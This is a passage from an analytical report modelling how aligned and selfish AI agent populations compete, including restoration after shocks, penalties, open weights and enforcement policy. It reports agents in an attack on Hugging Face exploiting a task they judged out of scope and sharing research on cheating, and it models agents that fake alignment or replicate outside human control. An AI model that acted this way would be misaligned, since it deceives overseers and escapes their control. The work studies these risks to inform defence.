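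The comparison is loose because all the agents in these teams were cooperative copies of Claude models, with no selfish agent to find. A trader also has a clearer duty to check its own partner than a coder has to check eight colleagues' work, though the trader might assume that someone else had already checked. Still, the results suggest that an aligned majority should appoint inspectors with real authority instead of relying on everyone to be vigilant. But attackers would then know whom to target, as with the hubs in Passaro and colleagues' networks.

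### When a 99 per cent majority is too small

The analysis so far covers selfish agents that can displace aligned ones only by growing faster. If they can also attack, their share of the population may be a poor guide to how dangerous they are. Suppose 99 per cent of a million agents are aligned, and each of the other 10,000 has a one in a million chance per year of causing a catastrophe that humans don't survive. The risk is then about 1 per cent a year, or 63 per cent over a century. Keeping the risk over a century to 1 per cent would mean having only about 100 selfish agents, or an aligned majority of 99.99 per cent. Adding ten million aligned agents to the original million would raise the majority to 99.9 per cent, but it would make humans safer only if the new agents stopped some of the attacks.

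A single agent can also do far more than its share of the work. According to an account that Chassang quotes, one agent in the attack on Hugging Face decided to build a system for delegating tasks and then directed hundreds of other agents.

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that good AI would defeat bad AI. In a 2016 Facebook post, which *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces, he proposed countering a malevolent AGI with a narrow AI built only to destroy it. He expected the narrow AI to win if both had equal computing power, because the AGI would have to spend some of its resources on taking over the world. He marked the post as not really serious, but he made a similar argument in earnest in early 2024. If someone built a badly behaved AI, he told TIME, there would be "smarter, good AIs taking them down", as police and armies do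 with people. He also wanted developers to release models openly, so that society would progress quickly and the "bad guys" would always trail behind.

An aligned majority must also divide its resources, because it has an economy to run and humans to feed. If it has 99 times the resources of its enemies but puts only one per cent of them into defence, it barely matches an enemy that puts everything into attack. If attacking is also ten times easier than defending, it would need to put about a tenth of its resources into defence.

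*What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) argues the opposite, that powerful good AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones. Attack may be easier than defence, the good AGIs may lack resources, and people may not trust them enough to let them act. Some threats can also be stopped only by preventing anyone from building the bad AGI. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or more resilient societies would be enough. He thinks people are unlikely to carry out the remaining, drastic options, such as forcibly preventing all AGI or relying on friendly AGIs that humans can't correct.

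His point about trust is a particular problem for aligned agents. The more carefully they respect the law and wait for human approval, the slower they will be against an opponent that does neither. Loosening these constraints would make them better defenders, but it would also make any that drifted out of alignment more dangerous.

Obedience to an owner isn't enough to solve this. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an essay on LessWrong, supposes that many people control obedient AGIs that can rapidly improve themselves. Vicious owners could then order an attack while better people were still hoping for peace. According to a later note, whoever gets AGI first will probably act to stop others from getting it, even if that is risky. Under this report's definitions, an AI that attacks humanity on its owner's orders isn't aligned.

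In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, responds to a scenario in which an AI wipes out humanity by 2030. He argues that if the strongest AI could cover the world's fields and forests with factories and solar farms by then, the second-strongest could fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters against engineered diseases. This is a fair reply to scenarios in which attackers use advanced technology while defenders carry on as before. But someone has to decide to install the filters before the attack, and even if an AI could install them quickly, there is no guarantee that anyone would ask it to.

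Computer security is probably the best case for LeCun's view. Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. He wrote in July that attackers had not transformed their operations even though AI that could help them deceive people had been available for years.

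Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes "Black October", a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise. He thinks the strain on emergency security teams may mean the system is working, since more people are now repairing software, but he expects the surge in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published the same month, describes a limited "defender's window" in which to strengthen protections before advanced offensive tools spread.

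LeCun's argument seems strongest where defenders own what is under attack, can repair it, and can survive a few losses while they learn. A large aligned majority would be an advantage in those cases. The argument is much weaker for a weapon that has to work only once, such as an engineered disease, unless the majority has prepared for it.

### What could replace a dominant coalition

The TIME interviewer also objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which good AIs wouldn't have if powerful models were open to everyone. LeCun replied that many Americans already have access to extremely powerful weapons, but this doesn't explain how the good AIs would keep control.

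In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi is concerned about an *evolutionary future*, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were less well nourished and suffered more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, and the larger groups won the fights over territory. Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future without strong coordination among many powers, a strong advantage for defenders, or a world government with a monopoly on force.

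A *world government* could ban a practice that helps those who adopt it, such as giving humans nothing. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and Assadi notes that even one that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time before Earth stops supporting life. Today's global institutions work more like norm enforcers. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds its help if it finds them trying to build nuclear weapons. A country that can manage without this help has little to lose, like a self-sufficient agent in the farming game.

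*Strong coordination* doesn't require a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. Each fisher drew a starting spot by lot and moved one along every day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. They enforced the system themselves, which was presumably easy because whoever held a spot that day would find any intruder on it. Countries have similarly coordinated on a global scale to limit CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

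Rival AI powers might jointly build "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement without taking orders from either side. Each side would have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with them. Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote software for inspecting nuclear warheads that looked legitimate but secretly helped a country cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a country could have got credit for dismantling fakes. He also doubts the common prediction that AGIs will cooperate easily by showing one another their code. If they resemble today's neural networks, they may understand their own code little better than we understand our brains.

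A *strong defensive advantage* would remove the need for a majority. Before ships could reach remote islands, hunter-gatherers such as the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean could keep their way of life whatever farmers did elsewhere. If defence became that strong again, even a small group of aligned agents could keep providing for the humans in its own territory. But selfish agents would be just as secure in theirs, and nobody could rescue the humans there. It is also unclear whether technology will favour defence in the long run.

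Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Someone who thinks each condition has an even chance of arising when the earlier ones have failed should put the probability at 12.5 per cent or more. To lower the bound to 1 per cent, they would have to be about 78 per cent confident of each condition, given that the earlier ones have failed. These figures assume that humans don't go extinct and AI systems don't seize power first, so Assadi multiplies them by the chance of avoiding those outcomes to get an overall probability.

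The bound is a minimum because these conditions only make it possible to resist competition. A world government could still allow competition to continue, or could itself choose to stop providing for humans.

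## When human support keeps AI lineages aligned

Humans can also put pressure on AI systems themselves, as long as those systems need something from people. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) study the need for repair after a disaster. Copies of a model share weights, hardware and power supplies, so a single failure can stop all of them at once. If people then mainly restore the copies that had been helping humans, a lineage that helps grows somewhat more slowly in ordinary times but is more likely to survive such a failure.

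### Why a lineage might insure itself

A companion paper, *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), explains the logic with a simpler example. In each generation, every copy of an agent either finishes its task or follows a rule of conduct. The environment rewards finishing the task in 80 per cent of generations and following the rule in the rest, and copies that chose wrongly leave no successors. A single copy does best by always finishing the task, but if every copy does that, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. The lineage grows fastest if 80 per cent of its copies finish the task and 20 per cent follow the rule, although each copy then succeeds only 68 per cent of the time on average.

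In Lo and Zhao's model, a generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting roughly three months to a year. As before, aligned instances give humans a share *s* of their output. In each generation, a shock hits all instances at once with probability *p*. Humans then restore each aligned instance with probability *q* and each selfish one with probability 1 − *q*, so *q* measures how accurately they target their help.

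Suppose that humans never make mistakes and the lineage can't restore itself. If a fraction *f* of its instances are aligned, sharing multiplies its growth by 1 − *sf* in a normal generation, and only the fraction *f* comes back after a shock. Growth compounds, so the best *f* is the one that maximises the average logarithm:

*p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *sf*)

Setting the derivative to zero gives *f* = *p*/*s*. With a 2 per cent chance of a shock and a norm that takes a tenth of output, **the best aligned share is 20 per cent**. Over 49 normal generations and one shock, a lineage with this mix ends up about 13 times as large as a fully aligned one, which gives up far more output than the protection is worth. A fully selfish lineage does not survive the shock.

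Since *sf* then equals *p*, humans receive only 2 per cent of the lineage's output. Asking more of each aligned instance doesn't help, because the lineage ends up with fewer of them.

### Theorem 1

Lo and Zhao's Theorem 1 adds human mistakes and self-restoration. Let *h* be the lineage's own capacity to restore its instances, as a fraction of human capacity. If humans give no rewards in normal times, the aligned share that selection favours is

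*f*\* = *p*/*s* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)/(2*q* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*h*/(2*q* − 1)

with negative values counting as zero and values above one as one. The first term is the *hedge*, the value of alignment as insurance. The second is *leakage*, the help that reaches selfish instances by mistake. The third is *substitution*, the lineage's own repairs taking the place of human ones.

For *p* = 0.02 and *s* = 0.1, the aligned share is:

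| Targeting accuracy (*q*) | No self-restoration | Self-restoration at 10% of human capacity | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0 |
| 90% | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Selection favours zero alignment if targeting accuracy is below about 85.5 per cent, or if the lineage can restore itself at more than about a fifth of human capacity. If people help aligned and selfish instances equally, alignment disappears even in a lineage that would die without them, because selfish instances get the same help without giving anything up for it.

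Rewards in normal times have a much larger effect. At 95 per cent accuracy and with no self-restoration, a reward worth 5 per cent of normal output raises the aligned share of the lineage from 15 to 31 per cent, and a reward worth 9 per cent makes the whole lineage aligned. But the 9 per cent reward is nearly as large as the output the lineage gives up to serve humans, and humans can provide it only while they own something the lineage wants.

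### If all the copies act alike

The theorem assumes that instances choose independently, which lets a lineage keep a steady mixture of choices. But copies of one model often behave alike, as the experiments on conformity showed. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao consider the opposite extreme, where all instances of a lineage make the same choice in each generation, so alignment becomes all or nothing.

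With the same *p* and *s*, a fully aligned lineage falls behind a selfish one by a factor of about 175 over 49 normal generations. To offset this, human restoration must favour aligned instances by more than that factor. If the lineage can't restore itself, humans must be 99.4 per cent accurate. If humans never make mistakes, the lineage's capacity to restore itself must stay below 0.6 per cent of theirs. Humans would then get a tenth of the lineage's output instead of a fiftieth, but these conditions are extremely demanding.

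The truth is probably somewhere in between, since a developer can give copies different jobs. The harder problem is that people usually repair a whole model rather than a single instance, so fixing the shared weights also brings back the selfish copies. Lo and Zhao accept this elsewhere in the paper, where a software patch serves every instance that depends on it.

Humans could instead judge whole lineages, restoring one only if it had given them a required share of its output. Lo and Zhao don't analyse this rule, but judging by their growth formula, it could bring humans more than instance-by-instance targeting, which would get them 1.5 per cent. If humans never made mistakes, a lineage that could restore itself at 5 per cent of human capacity would gain by handing over up to 6 per cent of its output to qualify. But one wrong verdict could destroy an honest lineage.

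### Would people restore the right systems?

An accuracy of 85.5 per cent is a demanding requirement. An institution that misjudges one system in ten and follows its own verdict 95 per cent of the time has an overall accuracy of 86 per cent, which would sustain an aligned share of about 1 per cent.

People have already brought back a model they liked. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025 and restored it for paying subscribers after users protested. Some had become attached to the model, which had a reputation for people-pleasing. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. OpenAI still retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, by which time only 0.1 per cent of users chose it on a given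 day.

Flattery can also distort people's judgement of a system's character. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants had more trust in both the competence and the morality of a sycophantic model. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found a weaker effect in three sets of human ratings. The answers people preferred were only somewhat more validating on average, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. So people don't always reward flattery, but they would have to judge whether a lineage had benefited humans in general, which is much harder than choosing between two answers.

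### How AI systems stop needing help

A lineage can also insure itself by investing in its own repairs. Selection then favours whichever insurance restores more instances per unit of output given up. If humans target restoration with 95 per cent accuracy and the norm takes a tenth of output, giving up 1 per cent of output through alignment brings extra restoration worth 9 per cent of human capacity. Selection favours alignment until investing the same 1 per cent in the lineage's own repairs would add more than that. At that point the aligned share drops from 15 per cent straight to zero, so someone tracking alignment would see no gradual decline to warn them.

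Population growth can have the same effect without any new technology. If humans can restore only a fixed number of instances, each instance's chance of help falls as the AI population grows. For example, if a lineage's own capacity starts at 5 per cent of what humans offer each instance, alignment ends once the AI population has roughly quadrupled, even with perfect targeting. Alignment can return if shocks cut the population back, but not if AI systems can keep growing without human help. Repairs that serve every instance, such as patches, avoid this dilution but are the hardest to target.

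*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a bargaining model. An AI that doesn't care about humans gives them resources only to keep its own production going. Suppose that humans need a tenth of all resources to be as well off as before AI, and that this share is also enough to sustain their work. Once the AI can produce 90 per cent as much without them, no exchange that benefits both sides can give them that tenth. Making the AI more capable doesn't change this condition unless it also makes the AI more independent of humans. Mohseni compares this to the history of horses and mules in the United States, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

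### When humans leave the checking to others

Checking which systems deserve help takes effort, and people who never check also benefit from the resulting alignment. Lo and Zhao therefore divide humans into those who target their help and those who help at random. If the first group never makes mistakes, at least 71 per cent of humans must belong to it for average accuracy to reach 85.5 per cent. Below that share, their checking produces no alignment.

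Even above 71 per cent, checking may not be worth the effort to those who do it. If its benefits reach everyone equally, people who check always do worse than those who don't, and checking disappears, whatever share of people start out doing it. If checkers get some benefit that others miss, checking can spread once enough people do it. Suppose this private benefit would be worth twice the effort if everyone checked. Checking then spreads only if about 83 per cent of humans already do it. Norm enforcers facing the same 10 per cent norm needed to make up only 53 per cent of the AI population.

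This part of the model seems the least realistic. It treats checking as an inherited trait that spreads or dies out over human generations of 25 to 30 years. People can change their minds much faster than that, and a government can tax everyone to fund one good inspectorate. The free-rider problem would then become the problem of getting voters to keep funding it, which may be easier to solve.

### Some alignment may not be enough

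Selection can favour some alignment and still leave too little for humans to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that the human population's growth rate per generation is

*γ* + Λ[*fβ*₊ − (1 − *f*)*β*₋]

Here *γ* is how fast humans would grow without AI, *β*₊ is the benefit from aligned activity and *β*₋ the harm from selfish activity. The factor Λ rises as AI becomes more abundant relative to humans. If Λ can rise without limit and AI outgrows humans without their help, humans survive in the long run only if the aligned share is above

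*β*₋/(*β*₊ + *β*₋)

If an aligned instance does as much good as a selfish one does harm, half of all instances must be aligned. In the example, restoration can keep at most 20 per cent aligned, so each aligned instance would have to do more than four times as much good as a selfish one does harm.

To see how often selection favours enough alignment, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of parameters from broad ranges, assuming that AI could not restore itself. Selection favoured some alignment in 7.9 per cent of combinations and enough alignment in 2.4 per cent. Adding a reward worth 20 per cent of normal output raised the share with enough alignment to 36.4 per cent. These percentages are not probabilities of survival, because the ranges are illustrative. For instance, there is no good record of shocks from which to estimate *p*.

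Luck also matters when restoration capacity depends on the size of the human population. A growing population then makes alignment more valuable, which helps the population grow further, and a shrinking one does the reverse. In one set of simulations with identical starting conditions, the aligned share reached the required level within ten human generations in 52 per cent of runs. Early shocks helped because they held back the AI population while humans built up restoration capacity.

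If AI can't restore itself at all, humans have some protection even from a mostly selfish AI population. As humans decline, they restore fewer AI systems, so the AI population collapses at the next shocks and humans recover. Lo and Zhao prove that, under this condition, the human population can't shrink towards zero for good. In their equations, though, it can become arbitrarily small and still recover, whereas a real population could die out at one of these low points.

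Unlike Theorem 1, these survival results depend on the equation for human growth. The equation doesn't model how AI activity changes food supplies, incomes or births. It also assumes that humans could support themselves without AI, so an agent that gives them nothing hurts them only if it also takes something from them. If selfish agents left humans alone, *β*₋ would be zero and humans could survive without any alignment. But if humans had come to depend on AI for food, losing that support could be fatal even without further harm.

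### Penalties that reward appearances

For now, humans can choose which AIs to restore and can also refuse to deploy or fund systems they judge selfish. If those judgements were always right, any penalty larger than what a system gives up by following the norm would favour alignment. Mohseni similarly finds that the expected sanction must be at least as large as the share aligned systems leave to humans.

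Mistakes make heavy penalties risky. Lo and Zhao compare four types when the norm takes 10 per cent of output and evaluators misjudge 10 per cent of instances. One type is selfish and another complies. A third pays 15 per cent of its output to look aligned, and a fourth pays 20 per cent to replicate outside human control. Their growth, relative to a selfish instance that nobody penalises, is:

| Penalty | Selfish | Compliant | Looks aligned | Escapes control |
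|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

Compliance is the most successful strategy only when penalties are between about 12 and 56 per cent. Below that range, selfishness does better. Above it, compliant instances lose more from following the norm and being penalised by mistake than they would from faking. More accurate evaluation widens the range. With 5 per cent errors, compliance does better than both faking and escape even under a total ban. But if faking is no more burdensome than complying, no penalty makes compliance the better strategy.

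In Harris's model, selection favoured deception when human judges rewarded it. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models how repeated alignment tests can cause deceptive beliefs to become fixed in a population.

Humans may also lose the ability to impose penalties. In another appendix, Lo and Zhao let people choose between relying on AI and keeping the skills to manage without it. If independence lowers their reproductive success by 30 per cent and AI fails them in 3 per cent of human generations, selection keeps only a tenth of people independent. Because the model makes the penalty proportional to that share, a maximum penalty of 50 per cent would shrink to 5 per cent, which is too weak to favour compliance in the table.

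### After the restrictions end

Once humans can no longer restrict which systems replicate, the alignment they established lasts only if something else still favours it. If people then help all systems equally, with the earlier values of *p* = 0.02 and *s* = 0.1, the size of a fully aligned lineage relative to a selfish one would typically fall to about 0.6 per cent of its starting value after 50 AI generations. Removing every selfish lineage beforehand would delay this. The least aligned of the remaining lineages would take over instead, until drift produced a more selfish one.

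The decline can be slow if humans still target their help. In three simulated cases, the average aligned share stayed at 87 per cent or more through the first human generation after restrictions ended, before declining towards 48, 20 and 38 per cent. The median time to approach those levels ranged from 12 to 45 human generations. In the case declining towards 20 per cent, the aligned share would eventually fall below the one-third share that humans needed in that example, but a survey taken decades after restrictions ended would still have looked reassuring.

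These simulations include only selection among fixed types, so real AI systems might change much faster. Another companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), compares selection with learning. Selection can take arbitrarily long if the best-adapted type starts out rare. Agents that learn and pass on what they have learned don't have to wait for that type to spread, and agents that also test variants of themselves can adapt faster still.

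Brennan and colleagues calculate how quickly learning could undo good conduct. Their agent has met a situation 1,000 times among humans, who always rewarded it for following a rule of conduct. It then moves to a training environment that rewards only finishing the task. If it gives every exposure equal weight, most of its copies will break the rule only after another 1,000 exposures. But an evaluator who checks one copy per exposure will more likely than not see a violation within 37 exposures. If the agent instead moves a tenth of the way towards each new example, most of its copies will break the rule after seven exposures, however long humans had trained it.

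## What this implies for how AI agents are deployed

Developers and governments can help an aligned majority mainly by releasing many aligned agents early, which raises the initial aligned share, or by limiting who can release and copy agents, which lowers the rate at which selfish ones arrive.

### Early release or restricted entry

The drift calculation for norm enforcers lets us compare the two policies, because the equation is the same if selfish newcomers take over a fixed fraction of the population each generation. For a norm that takes half of output, it gives:

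| Aligned share at the start | Selfish newcomers per generation | What happens to the aligned share |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1% | Collapses |
| 75% | 1% | Rises to 99% |
| 75% | 5% | Rises to 94% |
| 99% | 5% | Falls to 94% |
| 99% | 12% | Drops below half in 11 generations |

Releasing aligned agents early can push their share past its tipping threshold, but it doesn't affect where the share settles afterward. The rate at which new agents arrive determines both that level and how large a shock the aligned majority can absorb. If most agents are already aligned, restricting entry therefore looks like the better policy, though it works only while someone maintains the restrictions.

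Releasing agents early leaves less time to test them and gives thieves more copies to steal. Restricting entry reduces the number of useful agents, raises prices, and gives power to whoever decides who may enter.

A numerical lead may also matter little because the number of agents is growing so fast. The consultancy IDC counts 28.6 million active agents worldwide in 2025 and forecasts 79.4 million in 2026 and 2.2 billion in 2030, according to TMTPost's *IDC：2030年全球活跃Agent数量或将超过22亿个*. If that forecast is right, all the agents active in 2026 would make up less than 4 per cent of the 2030 population. New agents will run on whichever model is best or cheapest at the time, so an early lead lasts only if later developers adopt the norm too.

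These counts are rough. TechNode's *China's active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026) gives 4.95 million for China in 2026, only 6 per cent of IDC's world total, so the two counts probably define agents differently. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates capacity instead, finding that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on a cheaper one. Aligned agents could therefore be outnumbered by rivals running on cheaper models, even if the aligned agents had most of the computing power.

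### How many gatekeepers there are

Restricting entry at the frontier would involve only a few companies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Computing power is also concentrated. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

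Developers who choose freely between models often use ones outside the three big families. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify their parameters. Seven of the eight were Chinese. OpenRouter carries only part of the world's traffic, but its users show how easily agents can be built without the three families.

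### Open weights

Releasing the weights of an aligned model adds both aligned and selfish agents, because some users strip out the norm. Suppose 95 per cent of a million agents are aligned. An open release adds 500,000 more, and users strip the norm from a tenth of them. The aligned share falls only to 93 per cent, but the number of selfish agents doubles from 50,000 to 100,000. The release raises the aligned share only if the new agents follow the norm at a higher rate than existing agents do, which in this example is 95 per cent.

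Safeguards on open models are often easy to strip out. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, it got past the occasional refusal by retrying a few times. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also points out that nobody can monitor or withdraw copies of a model once it has been released. A developer who keeps a model closed can still release it later, which is a good reason to wait when the danger is unclear.

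However, keeping the best models closed gains only a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a public closed model had first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. In *Open-weight models*, the research organisation Epoch AI put the average gap at four months in May, compared with about three in October 2025. The gap in hacking ability is somewhat larger. AISI estimated it at four to seven months, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, at six to seven. Lo and Zhao's AI generation lasts three months to a year, so the delay is little more than two generations at best.

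Anyone who wants to run millions of open agents still needs chips, so governments could restrict chips instead. But chips are getting better at running agents. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing power grew only 2.6-fold that year, so each unit of it could run about three quarters more agents on average. The number of agents could therefore keep growing under a fixed limit on computing power.

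Open weights also have advantages for an aligned majority. AISI notes that users can run open models privately and that the provider can't change them, so a bad update won't automatically reach every copy. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital can't.

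Mozilla reports that Washington considered a ban on open models in 2026 and decided against it. A ban on all of them would probably be too broad, since many could do little damage even without safeguards. The case for keeping a model closed is much stronger if a single altered copy could cause a catastrophe, because no aligned majority could then make up for the release.

### One model family or several

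If all aligned agents ran on one model family, they could recognise one another easily, but a single fault could turn them all selfish. Using several families limits the damage from one fault, but probably leads to more mistaken refusals because agents have to judge partners built differently from themselves.

The earlier formulas show how many families an aligned majority would need. Suppose the norm takes a tenth of output, refused agents produce nothing, and enforcers catch half of their selfish partners:

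| Aligned partners each agent wrongly refuses | Largest selfish share the majority can reverse | Equal families needed to survive the failure of one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 3 |
| 5% | 36% | 3 |
| 10% | 29% | 4 |
| 20% | 12% | 9 |

When agents recognise partners from other model families poorly, each failure is harder to reverse. The aligned majority then needs either more families or better ways of recognising partners, and poor recognition is not a reason to rely on a single family.

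GPT, Claude and Gemini would be just enough in the first two rows if they had equal shares and failed independently. Neither condition seems likely, so limiting the largest family's share would help more than adding small families. Large buyers could apply such a limit themselves. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill recommends that armed forces get their AI from several providers to make coups harder. This would also reduce the harm from a shared fault.

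Having more families helps protect the majority from being outgrown, but it may also make a catastrophic attack more likely, because there are more families that could fail. If each has a one per cent chance of failing in a given year, the chance of at least one failure is 3 per cent with three families and 9 per cent with nine. That risk is acceptable if the others can recover, but not if one failed family could kill everyone.

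### What would let agents check each other's rules

An enforcer has to know what its partner is before it can judge the partner's rules. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the 30 agents they examined don't disclose by default that they are AI. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries in their index, and they found published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four agents.

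A signed credential could identify an agent's model, version and operator. The directories where agents find tools would be a natural place to require one. AISI collected 177,436 agent tools from public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to outside services. Credentials would raise the detection rate and reduce mistaken refusals, but they would also reduce privacy somewhat.

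A published constitution is weaker evidence. Anyone can attach the same text to a selfish agent, so without a credential, that agent can use it to pass as aligned. Even a genuine constitution shows only what the developer wanted. Chassang quotes the reasoning of two agents from the Hugging Face attack. One recognised that the exploit was "outside intended scope" but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. The other called the attack "clearly unethical" and refused. Reading their instructions might not have revealed which agent would refuse.

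A public constitution lets outsiders compare an agent's conduct with its stated rules. Without one, they can't easily tell whether an agent has broken its rules or never had them. If agents judged each other by observed choices instead, as Chassang suggests, they would need shared records of conduct, which could expose private business. An independent auditor could test agents and publish only the verdict, though everyone would then depend on the auditor's honesty.

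### Lessons from antibiotics and insurgencies

Training agents to recognise and report misconduct, as Chassang proposes, would raise both the share of aligned agents that check their partners and the chance that they catch selfish ones. He argues that these habits can stay useful even when an agent's other objectives change.

The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose one agent in a hundred misbehaves, and observers report 90 per cent of those agents and 5 per cent of the innocent ones. About 85 per cent of the reports would be wrong. Clearing innocent agents would be much easier if observers also kept the evidence.

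Chassang's comparison of weak checks to low doses of antibiotics also extends to how resistance spreads. Bacteria can share resistance by passing each other small rings of DNA, even across species. In the Hugging Face attack, an agent that arrived about ten hours after the message board was set up received another agent's research on cheating. Later agents also accepted its mistaken account of how their task was scored.

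Chassang concludes that laboratories that test agents under weak security put everyone else at risk. He wants standard procedures for containing a misaligned agent, tracing the files it made or used, and keeping those files away from other agents. He also wants oversight of stress tests to depend on the capabilities they might produce, as oversight of research on dangerous microbes does. For the riskiest experiments, laboratories could register their plans with an independent body.

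These rules should reduce the number of invaders that know how to evade detection, but they would also slow safety research. The comparison with antibiotics is imperfect because a weak antibiotic changes a bacterial population directly, as resistant bacteria survive and multiply. An AI model with fixed weights retains nothing from a test unless someone trains on the record or stores it where agents can find it. Controlling those records might therefore provide much of the benefit without reducing the number of tests.

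His third lesson comes from the "reserve" antibiotics that the World Health Organization recommends keeping for when other treatments are inadequate. Developers could similarly keep some of their most capable models for monitoring and intervention, so that other agents can't adapt to them in advance. This would help enforcers catch the best-disguised invaders. However, keeping a reserve conflicts with releasing the best aligned agents early, and it gives its holders an advantage over everyone else. The reserve would also need constant renewal, since open models match the capabilities of publicly released models within months.

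### Setting up human support in time

People can make following the norm profitable by supporting only the AI systems that follow it, but this works only while AI systems need people. People therefore have to build reliable inspection before AI systems can maintain themselves. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. Those companies could already make their services conditional on an inspection, and governments could do the same with electricity and permits.

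There may not be much time to build a support system. In the earlier example with a fixed human capacity for repairs, alignment ended once the AI population had roughly quadrupled. That would take about 11 months if the number of agents grew as fast as Li's measure of capacity, or about 16 months at the growth rate in IDC's figures for 2025 and 2026. The example's numbers are illustrative, but a support system that takes a decade to build could easily arrive too late.

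The burden would grow over time. Inspectors need funding from the start, and they will sometimes refuse help to an honest system. Later, people would have to keep control of repairs even after AI could do them more cheaply. Companies and countries that gave up that control would gain an advantage over those that kept it.

Slowing AI progress would provide more time. MacAskill suggests requiring human decisions in AI development, or internationally agreed caps on the number of chips or power stations built each year. He thinks limits on physical construction would be easier to enforce than limits on software, because other countries can see what is being built. But rules that only some countries follow would penalise the most responsible ones, so he expects most of these measures to need international agreement.

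### The case against making the norm permanent

A system that preserves a good norm can also preserve the flaws in that norm. The first version of the norm might give humans too small a share of resources, define "humans" too narrowly, or exclude AI systems that turn out to have interests of their own. MacAskill thinks we don't yet know enough to decide what rights AIs should have or how to divide the resources of space.

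Norm enforcement makes a flawed norm especially hard to correct, because enforcers would also boycott an agent that looks after humans but wants a better rule. MacAskill describes a human version of this problem in Forethought's earlier essay. If people could edit their own beliefs, social pressure might lead them to make their belief in the prevailing morality unshakeable. Agents that must share the same rules to have partners would face similar pressure from the beginning.

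The enforcing coalition is also a danger, because a group that can cut selfish agents off from trade can do the same to its critics. MacAskill warns that plans built around a single leading country or project increase the risk of autocracy. Even a democracy could become autocratic once its economy and army no longer need human labour. He prefers a leading country with power spread among several companies and institutions, a balanced coalition of democracies, or a fully global project.

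A licensing system that kept selfish agents out could also protect OpenAI and Google DeepMind from competitors, including ones that might challenge a corrupt coalition. By Epoch AI's median estimates, these two companies already used more than half of the computing power available to five leading developers at the end of 2025.

### Temporary commitments

MacAskill's remedy is to make major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. A more recent example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. It began under interim agreements, its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and those took effect four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

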